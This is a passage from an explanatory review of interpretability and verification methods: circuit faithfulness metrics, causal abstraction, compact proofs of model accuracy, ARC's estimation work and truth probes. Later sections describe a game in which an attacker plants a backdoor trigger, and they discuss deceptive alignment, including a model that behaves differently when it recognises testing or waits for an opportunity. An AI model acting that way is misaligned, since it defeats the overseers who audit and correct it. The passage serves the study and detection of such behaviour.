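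A faithful circuit can still leave out part of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical pathways, and either one is enough to give a logit difference of 4.0. A circuit containing only one of them reproduces the model perfectly. But if researchers remove that pathway from both the circuit and the model, the model still scores 4.0 and the circuit scores 0. A circuit is complete if it stays close to the model whichever part K of the circuit they remove from both:

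incompleteness for K = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Here F is the average logit difference, C is the circuit and M is the full model.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. Removing random subsets or whole groups of similar heads produced small gaps. A greedy search, which chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test. The worst subsets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't say what most of them had in common.

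A circuit is minimal if every part of it matters. Because backups can hide a head's effect, the team could remove other heads first and then check whether removing the head being tested made a difference. Every head passed, but removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its normal value.

The researchers also scored a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the main circuit's was off by 0.46. But removing random subsets or groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, so choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would have meant picking the worse explanation.

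### How the ablation changes the score

Faithfulness scores can be far from the ideal value of 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 3.48 for a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. A score above 1 means the circuit favours the expected answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against that answer. The scores moved slowly and unevenly towards 1 as the researchers lowered the threshold for including a feature.

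The score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them or whole paths
- what value to substitute
- which token positions to change
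- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

The same circuit can score very differently depending on whether researchers ablate components or connections. Suppose a circuit runs from head A to head B to the output, and B adds 3.0 to the logit difference. Head A also has a direct connection to the output, which isn't part of the circuit and contributes −1.0. Everything else in the model adds 1.0, for a total of 3.0. If researchers ablate only the components outside the circuit, A's direct connection remains and the circuit scores 2.0, or 67% of the full model's logit difference. If they ablate every connection outside the circuit, it scores 3.0, or 100%.

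Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues varied the testing method on this circuit and two others, they found that small, reasonable-looking changes often gave very different scores. They conclude that a faithfulness score partly reflects the experimenter's choices, and that the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation. So "87% faithful" means little unless the researchers also report the ablation. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues propose a unified framework for evaluating mechanistic claims, partly because there is no common standard.

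### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test whether researchers are right about what each component does, which none of these scores tests. It assumes that an explanation implies which activations researchers can swap without changing the behaviour.

Suppose the explanation is that a head passes on only one fact, whether the sentence contains a repeated name. If that is right, replacing the head's output with its output on any other sentence that has a repeated name should not make the model perform much worse. Neither should replacing the activations of components that are irrelevant under the explanation with activations from a random sentence. Researchers make all these swaps at once, working back from the output to the input, and measure how much worse the model performs. If it performs much worse,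 the explanation has left out something that the model uses.

A common score is the share of the loss recovered, as for SAEs, but the baseline is the loss with random swaps everywhere instead of with an activation deleted. An explanation as vague as "the whole network computes the answer from the whole sentence" gets a perfect score, because it permits no swaps and so the loss doesn't change. Researchers therefore have to consider how specific an explanation is as well as how well it scores. The full test can also take too much computation, because it separates every path from input to output, and as Miller and colleagues point out, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

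### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a more general theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Geiger (2025) uses it to describe activation patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis in the same terms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

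1. State an algorithm. Here it decides whether the first two objects match, then whether the last two match, and answers "yes" if the two results agree.
2. Map each of its variables to activations. In a small network with weights set by hand, two hidden units are equal exactly when the first two objects match, so together they stand for the first result. Two other units stand for the second.
3. Choose two inputs. In the base input both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". In the source input the first pair doesn't match.
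4. Work out the algorithm's answer to the base input when its first result comes from the source. The results are now "different" and "same", so the answer is "no".
5. Run the network on the base input, copy in the two hidden units from the source run, and check whether the network also answers "no".
6. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and for each variable.

The share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

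In trained networks, a variable is usually spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap values there and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search, the method in the dispute over the subspace patching illusion, trains such a map. In 2024 Geiger and others used it to find the matching algorithm in a trained network. Rotating the activations of a hidden layer was enough, although they had failed to find the algorithm in groups of neurons.

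Researchers still have to think of the candidate algorithms to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that people who test the wrong candidates may miss real causal structure. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use some procedure.

### Counting the explanations that pass

A perfect score would be stronger evidence for an explanation if no other explanation could get one too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether others could, using networks small enough to search systematically for rival explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

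They first listed every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

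One neuron can have several interpretations because the researcher chooses the cutoff that divides its activations into off and on. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if the cutoff is 0.25 and AND if it is 0.75. Either interpretation can be part of an explanation of the whole circuit if the researcher can find interpretations of the later neurons that are consistent with it.

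Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, even though the team searched only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four reduced it no further.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for larger models. A two-input gate has only four basic inputs, so a test has very few chances to rule out a circuit. Many of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a connection that hardly matters. But choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, and Méloux and colleagues question why a completely different explanation should be rejected for having one more neuron. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers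 alone. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should explain why.

### When the map does the work

A flexible alignment map makes the problem worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

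- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. If every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table. It can match activations to the inputs that produced them and supply whatever activation produces the algorithm's answer. The swaps then succeed because of the map, even if the network never computes the algorithm's variables.

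The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to train maps between Pythia language models and an algorithm for the indirect-object task that tracks the order of the names. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Maps limited to rotations and reflections came close to 100% only on the fully trained model. On the puzzle about matching pairs, however, a flexible map for an algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50%, probably because the map was too small.

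One reply is that an explanation can pass the test without being a good one. Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to old arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system runs any program. They are inclined to accept that the networks implement all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but they don't think every such fact explains much. For a single, precisely defined behaviour, they see little more to ask of an explanation than that it passes the test. But researchers usually also want to know what the system will do with new inputs, which a good explanation should help them predict. For example, if a child solves the puzzle with faces by judging whether they match, we can expect the child to solve it with arrows too.

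The best evidence for this reply comes from the 2025 experiments themselves, in which a map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another. Trying a map on new names, topics or formats is therefore a good test. Repeating the search on a network with random weights is a useful control here, as it is for SAEs.

Limiting researchers to linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the activations but not bend them, removes the worst cases but not all of them. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a model that stores the gender of a sentence's subject in one direction and uses a different direction to choose between "is" and "are". Suppose "the man" has values (−1, −0.5) along these two directions, "the woman" has (1, −0.5), and the model writes "are" when the second value is positive. Copying the value along the diagonal from the woman's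 run into the man's adds 1 to both of the man's values, giving (0, 0.5). The model now writes "are", so gender appears to control whether the verb is plural. Unlike in the subspace patching illusion, the model may use both directions all the time, but separately.

Another case in the paper is more worrying because researchers had proposed it as a real mechanism. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store a "carry the one" variable. If it does, replacing that variable with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A search using only rotations didn't find such a variable, but a map that could also stretch and skew two coordinates did much better. Removing those two dimensions lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions gave an average of 99.12%. The drop is a little larger than chance would suggest, and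 backup components may have hidden some of the damage, but a model that relied on this variable to carry should have done much worse.

They also plotted where normal prompts fall in the two dimensions. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the false variables, the prompts differed along one line, but the output changed along another. Researchers can check this before they trust the result of a swap.

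### Circuits in current models

Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace how a model reaches its answer to one prompt. They first build a replacement model that uses sparse features in place of the MLPs. The features come from a network similar to an SAE, trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. For each prompt, the researchers keep the attention patterns fixed so that each feature affects later ones additively. They can then map the main paths from the input through the features to the answer, and test those paths by intervening on the original model.

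The features don't reproduce the MLPs exactly, so the graph also includes error nodes, which make up the difference but have no description. If features contribute 7 points to the score of the chosen word and error nodes contribute 3, the graph leaves those 3 points unexplained. The graph also can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure depends on what they found satisfying, and it doesn't measure how often a satisfying graph is wrong.

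Arora and colleagues avoid error nodes by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "The parents", where the model has to prefer "are" to "is". They estimated each neuron's effect on this choice by treating the model as linear around each prompt. Then they tested the original model, keeping the neurons with the largest effects and setting all the others to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on new prompts, if the same neuron at two token positions counts as two.

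Their second score has the same name as Wang's completeness but measures something simpler. Researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. A perfect score is 0, which means the rest of the model has no more effect on the choice than a fully ablated model. A model with hidden backups would often fail this test, but the test needs only one ablation, while Wang's version requires a search through many subsets.

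Earlier researchers had concluded that neuron circuits were much larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues found that this was partly because those researchers had measured what the MLP adds to the residual stream. Measuring the activations of the neurons inside the MLP instead made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. The team also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, in which the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to the state, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer.

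These are the most practical circuits so far, but choosing between two verb forms in four kinds of sentence is a narrow task. The test also leaves the attention parts running. The researchers selected the neurons with the highest estimated effects, which finds one good circuit but doesn't rule out others.

### When rival explanations matter

A circuit can be a useful explanation even if others also pass the tests. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, it is enough that all the surviving explanations imply the same answer to the user's question. All 45,543 readings of the XOR network predict the same output for each of the four basic inputs, but they may differ completely on which neuron to remove to make it fail. A developer who wants to disable a dangerous ability therefore needs to know much more than one who only wants to predict the model's answers to familiar questions.

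If two explanations disagree about something important, the best next step is to find an input on which they make different predictions. Wang and colleagues did this with the indirect-object task. In their normal sentences, a model could find Mary by dropping either the repeated name or the subject of the last clause. They then added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names were repeated. A model that tracked only the grammatical subject would still have chosen Mary, but GPT-2 Small now preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the increase.

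This result supports the explanation based on repetition, but the model still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 77% of cases. The researchers also saw heads in the circuit attend to Mary's second appearance, which their explanation didn't cover. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The study didn't test circuits, but anyone who offers a circuit as a way to predict behaviour should show that it allows better predictions than the transcript alone.

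Rival explanations matter most when the claim is that something is absent. Suppose an auditor finds a circuit that explains a model's good behaviour and contains no step that checks whether the model is being tested. If a second circuit passes the same tests as the first but contains such a step, the auditor can't yet say that the model behaves well for reasons unrelated to testing. The auditor would have to rule out the second circuit, or prove a bound on the model's behaviour that holds whichever circuit is right. Finding more circuits without the step wouldn't be enough, because the second circuit could still be the right one.

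## Proving bounds on behaviour from a model's weights

Guaranteeing a bound regardless of which circuit is right requires a proof. The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input and count the failures, but this works only for tiny models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Researchers therefore look for shorter proofs, and an explanation of how the model works can help them find one.

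### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. The team trained 151 of them from different random seeds, and on average they were right on 99.92% of sequences. The goal was to prove a statement of this form about each one:

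average score over the input distribution ≥ b

Here a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and every sequence is equally likely, so b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The same form works for any property expressible as a scoring function.

There are only 64^4 sequences, or about 16.8 million, so the team could test them all. This took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gave the exact accuracy.

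To find shorter proofs, the researchers studied how the models work. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, so 50 gets about 480 times as much as 45. The head then copies whatever it attends to, which is nearly always the largest number.

Such a model only blends what it copies from the four positions, so the team could prove that if it is right on certain simpler sequences, it must also be right on a more complicated one. The simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the sequence (10, 63, 20, 5), they include (10, 63, 10, 5) and (20, 63, 20, 5). Checking only the simpler sequences takes about 4 million times less computation. The guaranteed accuracy is lower, because if the model fails on one simple sequence, the proof can no longer guarantee any of the complicated sequences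 that depend on it.

Still shorter proofs can't check every combination of three numbers, so they rely more heavily on the explanation of the attention head.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Test every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Test sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Shorter proof using more of the mechanism | 2^21 | 70.2% |
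| The same, without one algebraic trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |

Short proofs give weaker bounds because they assume the worst about each part of the model separately. Suppose a score is the sum of A and B, which both depend on the same input y. When y is 1, A is 5 and B is 1. When y is 2, A is 1 and B is 5. The sum is always 6, but a proof that adds the lowest value of each can guarantee only 2, because it allows for y being 1 and 2 at once. Someone who knows that B depends mainly on y can move B's average for each y into A before taking the minimum, which raises the guarantee to 6. The trick in the table works this way and doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

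### What a wrong explanation does to the bound

Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Compact proofs avoid this danger. Gross and colleagues proved that their calculation gives a valid lower bound whatever the model's weights, so a mistaken explanation can weaken the bound but can't make it false.

Proofs can also be used to grade explanations. Ordinary ablation replaces whatever an explanation leaves out with an average or sampled value, while a proof in effect uses the worst possible value. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length tended to give better bounds for models that the explanation fitted more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

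The bounds are much less useful against rare failures. A guarantee of 95.31% allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million sequences. If someone had trained the model to fail on one particular sequence, only the brute-force proof would be sure to reveal it.

### Why small errors accumulate

Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proofs further by replacing each matrix involved in computing attention with a simpler approximation. Each approximation was close, but the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

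Deeper models make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how the error bound grows from one layer to the next:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

Here εₗ is the bound on the error after layer l, δₗ is the new error from approximating that layer, and Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If every layer adds an error of 0.01 and every Kₗ is 1, the bound after ten layers is 0.1. If every Kₗ is 3, the bound is about 295.

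Real errors usually grow far less, because they partly cancel or point in directions that the layer hardly stretches. A proof can use this only if someone can show why it holds for the particular model. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists.

### Later work on compact proofs

Several papers have since extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof for the MLP in networks that do clock arithmetic, which earlier explanations had left as a black box. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers networks that learn operations such as combining two permutations. Researchers had published conflicting explanations of these networks, so the paper turned the old explanations and a new one into proofs. The new explanation gave better bounds from shorter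 proofs. Comparing proofs is a more convincing way to choose between explanations than comparing faithfulness scores, though it doesn't show that the best one tested is the only good one.

Until recently, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but reconstructs the activations of several layers from a single set of features. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, this method gave a meaningful bound within an MLP layer, but the bound for the whole model was too weak to be informative.

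Part of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the proof treats the strongest one as if it acted alone. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. A training penalty raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance of a penalised crosscoder, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. This is progress on one source of error, but the paper says the procedure isn't yet practical for large models.

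*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents algorithms that find circuits that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs, such as every slightly brighter or darker version of a photograph. Most circuit studies check agreement only on a sample of inputs. The proof covers untested inputs inside the region, but not those outside it.

### Estimates that don't need a full proof

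The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid accumulating worst-case errors by replacing worst-case proofs with estimates. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each of size 0.1. The total error is 10 if they all have the same sign, but typically about 1 if their signs are unrelated. A worst-case proof has to allow for a total of 10, whereas ARC assumes in its estimates that errors are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise.

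The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls these estimates "mechanistic", in a stricter sense than most interpretability researchers use. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, a mechanistic method never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The estimate therefore has to come from the weights, and a hundred harmless answers would be no reason to expect the next to be harmless.

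Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, show how this can work for networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights and random inputs that follow a bell curve. Their method goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. Describe the distribution of the inputs by its average and by how its numbers vary together.
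2. Use the weights to work out the same quantities for the totals that reach the next layer's neurons.
3. Work out how the nonlinear function changes them. For example, if a neuron's total follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron sets negative totals to zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.
4. Repeat until the last layer, and read off the average output.

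The method doesn't run any inputs through the network. The distributions become less like a bell curve as they pass through the network's layers, so the more accurate versions also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distributions differ from one.

The alternative is to run the network on random inputs and average the results. For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of ARC's method did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, at any fixed depth, their method does better than sampling once the network is wide enough, although the proof covers only networks whose nonlinear functions are polynomials.

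This could matter most for safety when events are rare. With 5,695 samples, a tester has only about a 1% chance of seeing an event that happens once in 570,000 runs. With about the same computation, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities that small with a typical error below 30%. Their method continued to beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 100 times rarer.

These estimates are not certificates, because the guarantee covers only the average error over many random choices of weights, and an estimate can still be badly wrong for a particular network. Training doesn't choose weights at random, and a hidden goal would be the kind of structure the method assumes is absent. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods with access to the weights also beat simple sampling in ARC's earlier experiments on more realistic models, but the team then moved to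 random MLPs to develop the theory.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to handle trained networks by watching training, recording structure as it forms and using that record to correct the estimates. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the record as an explanation in a formal language. It could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to a person, but only an algorithm would need to read it. ARC doesn't yet have a nontrivial example of this step that it fully understands, and according to the researcher's account, continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

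Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, sets out two bets in *returning to arc*. The first is that every surprising behaviour of a computation has an explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which Christiano thinks is less than 50% likely. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. For now, the way to find out how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple kind of maths problem is still to run it and count.

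### When a hidden trigger can be detected

Some questions about hidden behaviour have exact answers. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game between an attacker, who plants a backdoor, and a defender, who tries to notice when an input sets it off:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1 to each input.
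2. Chance picks one input from the distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, f*, from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to f on the trigger and may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the complete description of the function and run it on other inputs, while the attacker knows the defender's strategy. The class of functions is defendable if the defender can win with high probability.

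The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f, they could start with a function that already has an odd exception there and then "plant" a backdoor by removing it. The defender could not tell which of the two functions was the original.

With unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, take the functions that answer 1 to every number above some cutoff. They can give either answer to the number 3 alone. But no cutoff gives 1 for 3 and 0 for 5, and the same problem arises for any two numbers, so the VC dimension is 1. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is, up to a constant factor in the second term:

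max(1/2, 1 − VC dimension × ε)

The defender can therefore be nearly certain only if ε is far smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. Rarer backdoors are easier to detect because a simple class contains few functions that differ from f on only a tiny fraction of inputs.

The defender can exploit this by training a fresh function on answers from the suspect one. If ε is one in a million and the training set has 200,000 examples, the chance that it includes any altered answer is only about 18%. The fresh function will therefore usually give the original answer to the trigger, and the suspect function will disagree with it. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

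The learning method behind this proof generally takes exponential time. If a class has a fast learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore also efficiently defendable, but the reverse doesn't hold in general.

Decision trees show that inspecting the mechanism can be faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an output. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a uniformly random input needs more than 20 questions less than 0.1% of the time. Suppose the trigger needed at most 20 questions in both the original tree and the altered one. The two trees would then give different outputs on every input that matched the trigger's replies to those 40 questions, which is at least one input in 2^40. If the backdoor affects a smaller fraction of inputs than that, the trigger must need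 more than 20 questions in one of the trees. That tree is almost certainly the altered one, because the trigger was chosen at random. The defender therefore only has to run the tree once on an input and count the questions.

Neural networks have no such simple count. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, general programs can contain planted behaviours that a defender cannot find efficiently, even by reading the whole program. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so carefully hidden, though it could still produce a network that is hard to read. They also point out that a developer has the training data and the full training history, which the defender in the game doesn't. ARC's plan to watch training relies on this advantage.

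The paper uses backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it recognises signs of training and stops when they are missing. The analogy is weakest at the random trigger, because the situations in which a deceptive model would misbehave depend on what it learned, not on chance. Training fresh copies may also fail as a defence, since the process that made one model deceptive could make the copies deceptive too. The defender in the game examines one input at a time while the model is in use, which is easier than certifying before release that no trigger exists.

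### AI-written proofs

Writing proofs now takes people much less work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days, largely on its own, and which is 13 million lines long. People don't have to trust the model that writes such a proof, because a small checking program rejects any invalid step and makes the AI try again (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025).

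A month later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries and show that each will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a particular model of the processor and operating system. Within those limits, they are full certificates and cover far more inputs than anyone could test.

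Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal worked on both this project and the original compact proofs. If the same approach were applied to neural networks, AI could certainly remove the need to write each proof by hand, and it could search through thousands of proof strategies, whereas Gross and colleagues tried 102. But it can't prove a good bound from an approximation that is too loose, and if a fact about a network has no short proof, a faster prover won't find one. Software is easier to prove things about because programmers build it from parts with definite purposes, and a proof can follow those parts. Claude could also prepare fixes for the bugs it found in the libraries, while nobody can yet repair a fault in a language model with similar precision.

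### No specification for "no deceptive intent"

The software project also had a target that was easy to specify. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the project converted the libraries' existing automated tests into formal specifications. A computer can recognise a crash, so everyone agrees what the proof has to exclude. Cryptography has ready targets too. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used AI to prove cryptographic code correct against libraries of formal specifications.

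To prove that a model has no deceptive intent, someone would have to write an equally exact definition, and the obvious candidates don't work:

- **The model never states a falsehood.** An honest model can be mistaken, and a deceptive one can mislead people with true statements. A prover would also need a formal account of which statements are true.
- **The model never states something it disbelieves.** This is closer to what people mean by honesty, but it requires a definition of belief in terms of activations. If researchers use a "belief" direction found by a probe, the proof will be about that direction, whether or not it tracks what the model believes.
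- **The model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.** A model may have good reasons to treat a test differently, for example by declining to send a real email. A model with a deceptive goal might also behave identically in both cases because it is waiting for an opportunity that neither provides.

Any proof about average behaviour also needs a distribution of inputs. The proofs for the transformers that picked the largest number gave equal weight to every sequence of four numbers. Nobody can specify the distribution in advance for a deployed assistant, because it depends on what people and other programs will send.

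The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plan requires a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs, and ARC's researchers call this the most neglected part of the programme. They give the example of an AI that improves a user's situation and one that only makes the user think it has improved. A score based on the user's approval would reward both. ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, which would cover deception without a separate definition of it. But nobody has managed to state that idea as a precise conjecture, so there is nothing yet to prove.

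Narrower properties are easier to specify. A developer could define a set of forbidden commands, such as those that delete an audit log, and ask for a bound on how often the model issues one over a stated range of inputs. Such a bound would be valuable even if it didn't establish the model's intentions, but no current method can prove a useful one for a frontier model.

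## Reading belief and deception from activations

Researchers usually look for a model's "belief" direction by training a probe to separate true sentences from false ones. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about truth. Philosophers who have studied these probes want much more evidence before calling this a belief. Deception is even harder to identify because it also involves intent.

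### What makes an activation a representation

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal part that carries the information, from its content, what the information is about. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. With a truth probe, the vehicle is a direction in the activations, and the proposed content is "this sentence is true".

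Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions for saying that activations represent a property of the input:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Suppose BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Harding considers the explanation that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation can only be right if some activation can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. Two experiments could test this explanation. Removing the information about parts of speech should make BERT worse at judging grammar, and changing "verb" to "noun" for "waltzes" should make it accept the sentence.

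*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues against the third condition on the grounds that even a mostly inaccurate representation can support reliable success at a particular task. The condition still seems worth keeping for lie detection, because an auditor wants to know what the model believes when it is mistaken, and a probe that could only track the facts would not show that.

### Four standards for belief

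Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on settled facts that the model ought to know.
- Coherence: the readings fit together logically. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result.
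- Uniformity: the same way of reading the activations works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

Accuracy corresponds to Harding's information condition. Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation condition redundant here, because anything that represents truth can assign a sentence the wrong truth value.

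In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell published one of the first truth probes, which they trained on activations from true and false sentences such as "Penguins can fly". It was very accurate on their datasets, so it met the accuracy standard, at least for sentences like those. But the datasets contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. Guessing would give about 50%. What the probe had found was therefore not coherent enough to be a belief.

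Adding negations to the training data rules out only one of the properties a probe might track instead of truth. On any set of settled facts, truth coincides with others, such as being easy to check online or being something most Westerners believe. A coherence test can't rule these out by itself either, because a consistent record of what most Westerners believe would also pass.

There is also some evidence that the direction separating true from false sentences is not uniform. In 2023 Marks and Tegmark found that it can differ between closely related groups of sentences, such as positive and negative statements about cities.

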